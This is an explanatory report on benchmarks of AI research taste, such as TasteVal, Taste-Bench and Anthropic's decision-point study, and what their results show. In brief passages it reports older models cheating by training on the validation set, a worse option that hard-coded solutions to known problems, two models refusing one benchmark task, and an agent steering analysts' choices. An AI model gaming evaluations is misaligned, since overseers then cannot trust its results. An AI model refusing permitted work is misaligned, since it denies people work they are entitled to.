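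We also don't know how much deep ideas matter. For its April note, METR used Claude Code to help sort the 77 speedrun records by the depth of their ideas. Together, the records made training 31 times faster, and the shallow and moderate ideas account for a factor of roughly 21. Since speedups multiply, that leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deep ideas. Four of the records are credited jointly to a person and an AI system. All four are shallow or moderate, but METR points out that a random handful of recent human records would look much the same. One of the AI systems also noticed that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months.

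The factor of 21 probably understates what deep ideas contribute. Many early records came from importing techniques that other researchers had spent years developing, so a contribution that was shallow within the contest could rest on deep work done elsewhere. One gain of 30 per cent came from adopting a sophisticated, newly released library. Deep ideas can also spread further. Muon, a training method that one contributor invented for the speedrun, cut the time by 21 per cent and was later used in training much larger models, including Kimi K2.

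### Reasons to expect taste anyway

The premises about feedback show that training a model directly on its choice of directions would be slow and expensive, but not that this is the only way for it to acquire taste. People who expect taste to come with general progress can point to several other ways.

Pretraining data already contains a lot of human judgement. Researchers explain in papers why they chose a problem, reviewers explain why they don't believe a result, and people argue on research forums about what to try next. Olah advises people to learn from similar material, through exercises such as reading the history of science, watching what happens when others try an idea you had, and asking a mentor to rate a list of your ideas. These give noisier feedback than running the project, but can give orders of magnitude more of it. A language model can read far more of the written record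 than any student, which seriously weakens the premise that examples are scarce.

But the same record could teach a model to agree with everyone else. Olah quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who recalls that most of his errors came from listening to respected mentors, and that everybody first called most of his best work useless or uninteresting. Olah warns that such stories are subject to survivorship bias, since we hear less from people who ignored their mentors and were wrong. Still, a system that predicts expert opinion perfectly would reject a good idea whenever the experts do. It might have the taste of a solid colleague, which would be very useful, but miss the most important directions.

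General capability may also carry over to choosing directions. Knowing more, reasoning more carefully and noticing contradictions all help, and coding practice trains at least the last two. Jaffe and Sherburn measured rapid gains in experimental taste, but they think companies may not yet be training for it directly and that the gains could be a by-product of general progress. If so, the argument is partly wrong, because practice on other tasks has already produced some of this judgement. However, their tasks have fast, clean scores, so the gains are much weaker evidence about choices that take months to judge.

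Anthropic questions whether choices about long-term direction matter as much as people suppose. It describes daily research as largely a series of decisions about the next step. Insights as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If research is mostly short-term decisions, quick feedback can train most of the skill it requires. The speedrun history supports this view. But a series of sensible steps can still lead a team to build something that wasn't worth building, without any single step looking like a mistake. Anthropic's argument therefore works well for experimental taste but less well for problem selection.

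Anthropic's broadest argument, which is from precedent, is that research taste "might be just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes, reasoning about what other people believe, and solving linguistic riddles. This precedent carries some weight, because experts have often been wrong about such limits. But anyone can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, and the internet is full of examples. Research directions differ from jokes in the respects that the five premises describe, so the precedent is weaker evidence about them. Anthropic also calls it "genuinely unclear" whether current training methods and architectures could produce the ability to choose problems, and accepts that more computing power and data might not produce great research judgement.

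### What each side predicts

Ordinary benchmarks can't settle this, because one final score combines taste with implementation. An agent might reach a high score by choosing three excellent experiments, or by running thirty mediocre ones quickly and without bugs. Yilin Huang argued in a 2026 position paper that benchmarks of AI research need to measure research judgement separately, and Jaffe and Sherburn cite Huang for this division, which they used to build their own test. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that real research has more ambiguous goals, messier feedback and longer projects than benchmarks do, so rising scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. It calls for more tests of how well AI systems generate ideas and choose among them.

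With separate measurements, the two sides make different predictions.

| | If taste needs its own feedback | If taste comes with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments with a quick, clear score | improves fast | improves fast |
| The same work with the scoring rule hidden | newer models lose as much as older ones | newer models lose less |
| Choosing the next step in a real, messy project | improves more slowly | improves at a similar pace |
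| Problem selection | lags until developers train it directly | follows, perhaps after a delay |
| Giving agents a larger budget | they level off and people overtake them | they continue to gain |

If research is a chain of short decisions, systems that choose better next steps should also get better results on long projects, even if nobody has trained them to choose problems. If their steps improve but their finished projects don't, something other than the quality of individual steps is limiting the results.

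People who expect training on short tasks to produce research taste and people who doubt it both predict fast progress on tasks that can be scored quickly and clearly, so a model that beats human experts on such tasks is weak evidence for either view. Testing how well models choose research problems would best distinguish the two views, but that skill is also the hardest to measure, for the same reasons that it is hard to train.

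## Measuring how well models design experiments

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn released in October 2026, scores a model's experimental taste by how much computing it needs to match a human expert. The best of the 20 models needed less than half as much as the expert. But people had chosen the problems, and a program could score them within minutes.

### A run from start to finish

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the benchmark's eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them. They published the data-selection project as an example. It isn't one of the eight tasks, but a run on it would follow the same steps.

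The Researcher, the model under test, starts with the instructions, the pool of web text and a *validation set* of clean text in each language for checking progress. The final score comes from a separate *test set* that the Researcher never sees, because anyone who tries enough filters will eventually find one that happens to suit the validation set. The Researcher may ask the Coder to trim pages, repeat them or rank them with an existing language model, but not to translate them or write new ones.

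The Researcher then describes an experiment, and the first monitor rejects the description if it is vague or dictates the code. In a trial, the monitor's verdicts matched Jaffe and Sherburn's on all 30 descriptions. A rejection uses no processor time, so the Researcher can rewrite the description and submit it again.

Once a description passes, the Coder assembles the text and trains the small model. Meanwhile, the Researcher can monitor the error, cancel the experiment, or query another model, the Liaison, about the Coder's progress. The finished report lists the error in each of the nine languages, and the Researcher then chooses what to try next.

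The run ends after one H100, an Nvidia AI processor, has worked for 40 hours, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Only time when the processor is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher can think at length without using any of them. It can mark one of its trained models as its official submission, and that model's test score is the result of the run.

The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, including those where a human expert is the Researcher, and it is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. A better score should therefore come from better experiments rather than better code.

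### The tasks and the experts

The eight secret tasks involve both text and images. They include choosing pretraining data, pretraining and fine-tuning models, predicting human preferences, and making a model resist prompts meant to manipulate it. Each took about 30 hours to design and build. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to cheat on every task before accepting it. They chose tasks on which the best possible score is far above an expert's, so that a model can overtake people and still have room to improve.

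They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert had research experience related to the task and spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

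This comparison is fairly hard on the models, because each model's score is its average over six attempts at a task, while the human score is the best of about three attempts. However, three people are a small sample of any research field, and a different three might have scored higher.

### Two measures of success

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ processor hours the model needed to reach the same score

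Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. They count the weaker run's whole budget and the stronger run's hours until it first reached that score. The multiplier is the expert's hours divided by the model's. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model finishes after 40 hours with a score the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

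A multiplier of 2 means that the model reaches the same result in half the time on the same hardware, which isn't the same as needing half the hardware. Each run uses one processor and does one experiment at a time, so every experiment can build on the one before. Extra processors would allow more experiments at once, but they wouldn't add more rounds of learning from the results.

This direct comparison works only for models near human level. All models that fail to match the expert's first submission would get the same multiplier, however bad they were. Models that beat the expert's best score would differ only in how long they took to reach it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into human units using models that both references can measure. The conversion adds uncertainty because the ratio between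 two references varies up to ninefold from task to task.

The second measure, the *performance multiplier*, ignores how long a run took and looks only at its final result:

performance multiplier = (model's final score − naive score) ÷ (expert's final score − naive score)

The naive score comes from a deliberately weak submission that took no taste to produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the naive submission has an error of 4.0, the expert's has 3.5 and the model's has 3.4. The model cut the error by 0.6 and the expert by 0.5, so the performance multiplier is 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2.

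The two measures can diverge because progress usually slows during a run. Suppose an expert achieves 80 per cent of the eventual improvement in the first 10 hours and the rest by 40. A model that ends its run with 80 per cent of that improvement has a performance multiplier of 0.8 but a compute multiplier of 0.25, because the expert got that far in 10 of the 40 hours. If its successor matches the expert's final score at the end of the budget, both multipliers rise to 1, which is a gain of a quarter in performance but a fourfold increase in the compute multiplier.

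### Results for 20 models

The best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for which METR (2026) published a pre-release evaluation that September. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 | 0.70 |
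| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies wholly above 1, so the others in the top four may be no better than the experts. The interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, running from a slight advantage to a fourfold one. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused to do one of the eight tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored everyone on the remaining seven, Opus 5.5's multiplier hardly changed, at 2.25.

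The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can vary by orders of magnitude from one task to another. A different set of tasks would probably raise or lower all the models' multipliers together, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than the figure for any one model.

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months (interval 6.6 to 54). Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn located the turning point by testing a break at each model's release date. The best fit was 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The median estimate of the recent doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when they varied the analysis, for instance by dropping the two newest models or by comparing every model directly with the experts. However, the evidence for the speed-up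 comes from less than a year of releases.

Newer models also make better use of a long run. After the first 30 hours, 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's runs improved their chosen submission, compared with 21 per cent of GPT-5's. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often found one workable approach and adjusted its settings for the rest of the run.

### Why final scores haven't accelerated

The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant break in the trend. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, but the performance multiplier rose only from 0.70 to 1.14. So the newest models reach expert-level results much sooner than their predecessors but finish only slightly ahead of the experts.

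Progress slows within a run, which could explain much of this difference. When the expert's last few improvements take most of the budget, a small gain in a model's final score saves many hours. The compute multiplier would then grow faster as models approached expert level, even if their final scores rose at a constant rate. Jaffe and Sherburn's results for smaller budgets fit this explanation. They recalculated both trends as if the runs had ended earlier, when scores are usually still climbing quickly, and the two measures moved closer together. The recent doubling time of the compute multiplier became longer, while that of the performance multiplier fell from 14.6 months to 10.5 with a five-hour budget.

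Alternatively, final scores may have accelerated, but too little to detect with so few models. The best candidate for a break in the performance multiplier is also December 2025, and a pattern that strong would appear by chance about 12 per cent of the time.

In either case the savings are real, because a company that gets the same result from half the experiments can use the rest of its computing for something else. The compute multiplier is also the number forecasters need. But if its growth depends on how quickly returns diminish within a run, the three-month doubling may not apply to research where returns diminish differently. The doubling also wouldn't show that models' insight into problems is growing at the same rate.

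### Dividing the roles and buying more thought

Jaffe and Sherburn used Opus 4.8 to test whether splitting the roles affects the results. Its compute multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. The interval for the ratio of the two runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so the test could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Working alone, Opus 4.8 launched about three times as many training runs but scored its work half as often, and it was slightly more likely to chase meaningless changes in the validation score. It also cost about half as much, at $101 per run instead of $190.

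An agent based on Opus 5.5 also read every run to check for cheating. It flagged no official submissions from the four leading models, but it did flag some from older models. The most common violation was training on the validation set. People confirmed the flags before discarding a submission, but this review wouldn't catch cheating that the agent had missed.

The amount of thinking made a larger difference. Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the medium one and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep working while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On six of the tasks, this made it 1.38 times as efficient as the highest ordinary setting and cost 53 per cent more. The interval for that estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

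Opus 5.0 now commonly wrote down a numerical prediction before running an experiment, listed the results that would make it stop, and searched the literature more widely. Most researchers would count these habits as part of experimental taste, and Opus 5.0 was already capable of them. Some of what looks like missing taste may therefore be a lack of time spent thinking, which is easier to fix than a lack of ability.

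### Hiding the scoring rule

In ordinary TasteVal tasks, the Researcher knows exactly how its work will be scored and can check its progress at any time. Real research is seldom like this, and researchers often have to build their own imperfect measures. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the Researcher knows that its work is scored but not how. It has no validation set and never sees a score.

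The instructions for the data-selection project could have asked for a good multilingual model without saying that all nine languages count equally. A sensible Researcher might then use most of the budget on Mandarin and German, and do badly for a reason unrelated to its skill at filtering text. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to include enough information in the instructions that luck wouldn't decide the result.

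| | Scoring rule known | Scoring rule hidden | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% |

Hiding the rule roughly halved the compute multiplier. The experts could see the rule, so the lower figures don't show how the models would compare with people who couldn't. The experts would probably also have done worse without seeing it.

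This test addresses whether taste comes with general capability or needs its own feedback, since only the first view predicts that newer models lose less. Opus 5.0 kept a slightly larger share than Opus 4.5, but the intervals are wide, at 19 to 104 per cent for Opus 5.0 and 13 to 110 per cent for Opus 4.5. With four tasks and two models, the result fits both views, and neither model's drop is statistically significant by itself.

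The transcripts are more suggestive. Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data for this, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden test would contain and looked for similar public data. Opus 5.0's approach is a better way to handle an unclear goal, and the improvement appeared between two models of the same family.

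### Predicting results before an experiment runs

A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. To test this skill, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from four tasks, some proposed by people and some by models. They gave each model a description of an experiment and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores, then asked it to predict the new experiment's score.

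They compared the size of each mistake with how much scores had been moving in that run:

scaled error = size of the prediction error ÷ average change between consecutive earlier scores

Suppose the earlier scores, again invented, were 3.50, 3.40 and 3.46. The changes are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. If the model predicts 3.41 and the result is 3.45, it is wrong by 0.04, and the scaled error is 0.04/0.08, or 0.5.

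Predicting the last score again gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Nobody could reach zero, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each and estimated the unavoidable error to be at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and this limit.

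Progress here has been gradual, at about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If the fitted curve continues, models will close 90 per cent of the gap by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. This is much slower than a doubling every three months. The two results are compatible, because a Researcher can do well with mediocre predictions if each experiment takes few resources and it learns from the outcome. But prediction matters more as experiments take more resources.

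### New combinations, but no inventions

Jaffe and Sherburn also asked whether any of the models' ideas were new. Claude Fable 5.0, with web access, sorted 540 official submissions from 18 models into four classes. *Tuned* submissions follow a known recipe and adjust its settings. *Composed* ones combine several published methods in a way nobody has published. *Modified* ones change the structure of at least one borrowed method, and *Invented* ones contain a structural part that doesn't exist in the literature.

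In the data-selection project, trying different thresholds for a standard quality filter would be Tuned. Adding a published method for deciding how often to repeat scarce text would make the submission Composed. Redesigning the filter so that its criteria changed during training might count as Modified.

None of the 540 submissions was classified as Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, including failed and rejected proposals. Most submissions were Tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 and Composed in runs above it. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 for any earlier model.

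The experts didn't invent any methods either, so these results don't show that models lack the creativity of human researchers. Of the experts' submissions, 20 per cent were Tuned, 72 per cent Composed and 8 per cent Modified. Within 40 hours on one processor, people also seem to succeed by combining known methods well. Because the tasks apparently didn't require new methods, the benchmark can't show whether models could match experts at inventing them. If frontier research does require new methods, the present trend could slow down, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge.

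### Where the experts were still better

The experts handled noise more carefully than Fable 5.1 did. The strongest of them began by measuring it, whereas the model rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Two older models showed the same weakness when METR tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun.

People were also quicker to drop an idea. The baseline experts proposed about 49 experiments per run and cancelled about five. Opus 5.5 proposed 24 and cancelled one or two, and GPT-6 Astra cancelled about one in every seven runs. Fable 5.1 tended to pack several training runs into one experiment and usually cancelled only when something had broken. The experts typically changed one thing at a time, which makes it easier to tell what caused a result.

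The experts also asked more questions than the models. All the experts used the Liaison, asking a median of 28 questions per run. The models used it in only 69 per cent of their runs, asking a median of four questions in those runs. Some of the difference may reflect unfamiliarity, because the experts were learning an unusual way of working. The monitor rejected about six of the experts' descriptions per run, mostly for vagueness, and far fewer towards the end than at the beginning. Jaffe and Sherburn don't regard the rejections as clear evidence that the set-up held the experts back, because rejections used no processor time.

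The models came out ahead despite these weaknesses, perhaps partly because TasteVal's scoring is deliberately low in noise. Mistaking luck for progress does less harm there than it would in a field where every result is uncertain. A model that doesn't repeat its experiments could do much worse in such a field.

### How far the result carries over

TasteVal leaves out problem selection, so Jaffe and Sherburn warn that its trend may overstate progress in research taste if models improve more slowly at choosing problems.

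Scoring a submission typically takes under ten minutes, and people on both sides of the argument about short-task training expect rapid gains on tasks that can be scored this quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn gave their tasks an average of 7.5 on METR's 16-point messiness scale, compared with about 3.7 for METR's original time-horizon tasks. By that measure, TasteVal is closer to real research than many benchmarks. But they did the rating themselves, and they note that the kinds of messiness their tasks lack are among the most important, such as having no clean measure of progress.

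Keeping the tasks secret prevents models from memorising solutions, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the eight tasks represent AI research. The experts worked without AI, so the benchmark compares models with unaided people. A company deciding how to organise its research would also want to know how much better an expert working with a model does than the model alone.

The test may also understate what models can do. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including processor time, while an average expert run cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. Jaffe and Sherburn put little effort into improving the software around the models, and think that matching the experts' budget could raise performance substantially. Spending the extra money on more thought would be a fairer comparison than buying 32 separate runs, which would use 32 times the processor hours, the scarce resource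 in the compute multiplier.

On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn published cost curves, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the models had leveled off and people had overtaken them, but that didn't happen here at these prices. This counts against the view that agents can find only the easiest improvements, at least on problems of this size. A longer project might still reveal a limit, although Jaffe and Sherburn saw no clear sign that a larger processor budget would put the experts ahead.

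METR has since tested models on work that no program can score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models in one test had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful evaluation requires deciding what is worth finding out. In TasteVal, that is decided before a run begins, so a model could fail in these ways and still run experiments at an expert level.

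## Measuring choices at turning points in a project

TasteVal gives a model one score for a run of up to 40 processor hours, and that score combines the effects of many good and bad choices. Another kind of test measures one choice at a time. Testers search the record of finished work for a *decision fork*, a point where two directions were open and the later record shows which did better. They hide everything after the fork, ask a model which direction to take, and compare its answer with what happened. Because the work is already done, they don't have to wait for feedback.

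### Repairing a damaged model

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu et al., 2026) used this method to build Taste-Bench, a set of 502 questions. In one of them, an agent has to repair a language model with a corrupted embedding table, which holds the numbers that represent each token. The damage has raised the model's error from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent has web text to train on and a smaller, undamaged model for comparison. It first fills the table with random numbers, which makes the error worse. Then it notices that the numbers in the damaged table are much smaller than those in the smaller model's table, and suspects that something has scaled the whole table down.

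The record stops there, and the model under test can either train the damaged table on the web text, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, or try a finer range of scale factors. Training is the right answer, although the agent's reasoning points towards scaling. The attempt that trained the table reduced the error to 7.38, while the attempt that tried more scale factors reached only 10.15.

Ideally, the right answer would be the direction with the better average result across all the ways the rest of the work could go. But the record usually contains only one attempt in each direction, so luck or a bug could make the worse direction look better. Much of the work in building Taste-Bench was removing such cases.

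### Finding and filtering the forks

The damaged-model question comes from two parallel attempts at the same task, one of which was more successful. A generator model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads both attempts in full, finds the point where they diverge, and describes each direction neutrally. It must reject the pair if the difference in results came mostly from a typo, a crash or luck. In 159 of the 172 questions built from parallel attempts, the same model made both attempts, so the comparison is a little like a randomized experiment on the choice of direction.

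The other 330 questions come from detours, where an agent took one direction, hit a failure and recovered with a different approach. Each question is set at the moment before the mistake. In one example, an agent was looking for the formula behind a table of data. It had worked out that the answer was close to 1/X4 and that the remainder depended on another variable, X3. It could fit simple additions and subtractions of X3, or try each of the allowed functions of X3 in turn. It chose the additions and subtractions, and the best fit was wrong by up to 0.54. It then tried the functions and found that the missing term was the cosine of X3, which matched all 1,000 rows almost exactly.

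For each detour, the generator has to quote the lines where the agent commits to the first approach, fails, changes course and succeeds. A program checks that the quotes are genuine and in the right order. Detours capture mistakes that an agent noticed too late, while parallel attempts also capture mistakes that it never noticed.

Four other models then filter the questions. They first see only the two options, without the task or the work so far. If all four pick the right one, Pan and colleagues discard the question because its wording gives the answer away. In one discarded question, the worse option was to hard-code solutions to three known programming problems and return nothing for the rest. Next, the four models see the full record, including how both directions ended, and Pan and colleagues keep the question only if all four agree with its label. They dropped one question because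 the option labeled worse had only run out of time, and the task never mentioned a time limit.

The filters kept 502 of 4,657 candidate forks. Two human reviewers then read 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had removed. After seeing how each direction turned out, they expressed a clear preference in 172 of their 200 judgements, and 170 of these matched the label. In the other 28 judgements, they saw no meaningful difference or thought that the choice didn't explain the result. The labels therefore seem mostly sound, though the 98.8 per cent agreement that Pan and colleagues report excludes those 28 judgements.

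The questions are less related to research than the benchmark's name suggests. Only 112 come from AI research tasks, taken from transcripts METR published of older models' attempts. The other 390 come from attempts by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks in real software projects. In one of these, the choice is between copying a whole block of login settings and selecting five fields from it. Selecting the fields is right because a hidden test checks for exactly those five. This choice is about how to write the code, so the question tests implementation more than research taste.

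### Right in both orders

Many models change their answer when the same two options appear in a different order. Pan and colleagues therefore ask every question twice, swapping the options the second time, and count it as correct only if the model is right both times. A model that guesses at random will be right both times on ½ × ½, or 25 per cent, of the questions, and one that always picks the first option will score zero.

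But a model can score above 25 per cent without useful judgement if its answers don't depend on the order of the options. Suppose a model always picks the more ambitious option, and ambition has nothing to do with which option is better. It will be right both times on about half the questions. We therefore also need to know how often each model changed its answer when the order changed.

| Model | Score | Right in both orders | Changed with the order | Wrong in both orders |
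|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 292 | 54 | 156 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.5% | 288 | 50 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 254 | 51 | 197 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.0% | 231 | 99 | 172 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.3% | 204 | 114 | 184 |

The score is the average of a model's percentages on engineering and research, so the 112 research questions count for half of it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 14 models. It gave a consistent answer to 448 questions and was right on 65 per cent of them, clearly better than a coin toss but not by much. Claude Opus 5 did better on research, with 64.3 per cent to Sol's 62.5, a difference of two questions.

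Pan and colleagues don't give a human score, so we can't tell whether an expert would do better. They also didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models on TasteVal.

In engineering, the models scored much lower on detours (35.9 per cent on average) than on parallel attempts (58.1 per cent). This may partly be a selection effect. A detour question exists only because a capable model, working as an agent, chose the worse option, so other models may also be prone to choosing it. In research the two kinds were equally hard, perhaps because older models made those mistakes and newer ones are less prone to them.

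### Evidence that comes later

Pan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 how far past each fork an observer would need to see before the right choice became clear. They call this distance a time horizon, but it is unrelated to METR's measure of the same name.

| What makes the right choice clear | Questions | Mean score of the 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact that is already visible | 158 | 62.3% |
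| Several hints that are already visible | 219 | 42.9% |
| The first observation after the fork | 56 | 31.5% |
| A completed check or further work | 69 | 21.0% |

The mix of questions explains little of this steep drop. If each of the four kinds of question (parallel or detour, engineering or research) had the same difficulty at every level, the mean would fall by only about 4 points from the top row to the bottom one. GPT-5.5 had the right answers when it sorted the questions, so it may have overestimated how clear some of the early evidence was.

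A quick check, such as running one test, would settle 56 of the 69 questions in the bottom row, while the other 13 require substantial further work. Models therefore did badly even on questions that need little foresight. Thirteen questions are too few to measure how well models make choices whose results take weeks or months.

A mean of 21.0 per cent is also below what random guessing would give. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in both orders on 15 of these 69 questions, and it probably chose the worse option in both orders on more than 15. Otherwise, at least 39 of the 54 questions where its answer changed with the order would be in this group, which contains only a seventh of all the questions. At many of these forks, the visible evidence may favour the worse option, as the clue about scale did for the damaged model. The first filter makes such forks more common in the benchmark because it removes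 questions where the better option looks better to all four models.

More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy changed by −0.2 points (interval −3.2 to 2.8) between its lowest and highest reasoning settings, and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2 points (interval −1.6 to 6.0). Both models reasoned longest on the questions in the bottom row, where they did worst. In TasteVal, by contrast, Opus 5.0 did considerably better with more thought. This may be because a TasteVal Researcher can use extra thought to design a better experiment and then learn from the result, while a model at a frozen fork can't gather more evidence. The one exception was Luna's score on the research questions, which rose from 43.8 to 54.5 per cent, or by 12 questions. Sol's didn't rise, so this could be chance.

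### Coding scores and fork scores

If judgement comes with coding skill, the best coding models should also be the best at choosing directions. Pan and colleagues compared models' scores on Taste-Bench with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. They left out three models that often failed to give a readable answer. Across the remaining 11, the correlation was 0.63, so differences in coding scores account for about 40 per cent of the variation in Taste-Bench scores. On the engineering questions alone, the correlation was only 0.37, even though those questions come from coding tasks.

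Some models ranked very differently on the two tests. GPT-5.5 was eighth of the 11 at fixing bugs but second at choosing directions, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was fifth at fixing bugs and tenth at choosing directions. The top four models on SWE-bench Verified scored within 4.0 points of each other, but their scores on Taste-Bench spanned 10.7 points.

This suggests that coding skill and judgement are partly separate, but 11 models are too few to show how separate. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.04 to 0.89 for the overall correlation and from −0.30 to 0.79 for the engineering one. The true relationship could be very weak or very close, and the engineering correlation may not be lower than the overall one. Random error in either test would reduce the correlation even if both measured the same ability, and some models used different reasoning settings on the two tests.

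Even a stronger correlation wouldn't have shown that better coding leads to better judgement, because models with more training and better data tend to improve at many things together. Comparing models at one date also can't show whether judgement catches up later.

### Wrong turns at Anthropic

Anthropic has compared successive models with its own researchers. It examined Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. It picked 129 moments where the researcher took a detour before the session got back on track. It showed several Claude models only the work before the detour and asked each to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's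 choice.

The judge preferred the proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 55 per cent for Opus 4.6, 59 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 64 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

It would be easy to conclude that Claude overtook Anthropic's researchers during the winter, but Anthropic warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it deliberately chose moments when the person could have done better. A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher and a model are equally good, and each independently picks a good next step 70 per cent of the time. If both steps are good or both are bad, the judge chooses between them at random. Over all moments, the model wins half the time. Now keep only the moments when the researcher's step was bad:

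model's share of wins = 0.70 + (0.30 × ½) = 0.85

The model is no better than the researcher, but it now wins 85 per cent of the time. Under the same assumptions, a model that never picked a good step would still win 50 per cent of the time, because the judge would be choosing between two bad steps. So a score of 51 per cent doesn't show that Opus 4.5 had matched the researchers.

Selecting the researcher's best moments has the opposite effect. In the example, the equally good model would win only 0.70 × ½, or 35 per cent, of those comparisons. Anthropic also tested 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic did this to check the judge for bias, and the result shows that the judge doesn't automatically prefer Claude's ideas.

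Together, the two samples allow a rough guess at how a model would do across a whole session. If *d* is the share of moments when the researcher takes a detour, then:

model's overall share of wins = 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

If researchers go wrong at one moment in five, the model wins about 29 per cent of the time. It would win half the time only if they went wrong at 68 per cent of moments. The estimate is crude because the two samples leave out moments when the researcher's choice was merely adequate, and Anthropic doesn't give a separate figure for Mythos Preview on the strong moments. Still, it suggests that in April 2026 Anthropic's researchers were better than Claude at choosing the next step.

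The trend across models is more informative than any single score. All the models faced the same 129 moments and the same human choices, so selection raises all their scores but can't explain why the later models did better. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. If we treat the results for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview as separate samples, the interval for the 13-point gain runs from about 1 to 25 points. The models' judgement about next steps probably improved over those five months, but the rate of improvement is very uncertain.

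Another complication is that the researchers were working with Claude when they took these detours. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, and 86 per cent of the time they chose the option the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Some of the "human" mistakes may therefore have been Claude's suggestions. An older model might make the same suggestion again and gain no advantage over the researcher, while a newer model with different habits would look better. Part of the trend could then reflect Claude improving on its own earlier advice.

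### A recorded outcome or a judge with hindsight

Taste-Bench's detours are points where AI agents went wrong, which probably lowers the models' scores, while the detours in Anthropic's study are points where people went wrong, which raises the scores. The scores of 59.7 per cent on one and 64 per cent on the other therefore can't be compared.

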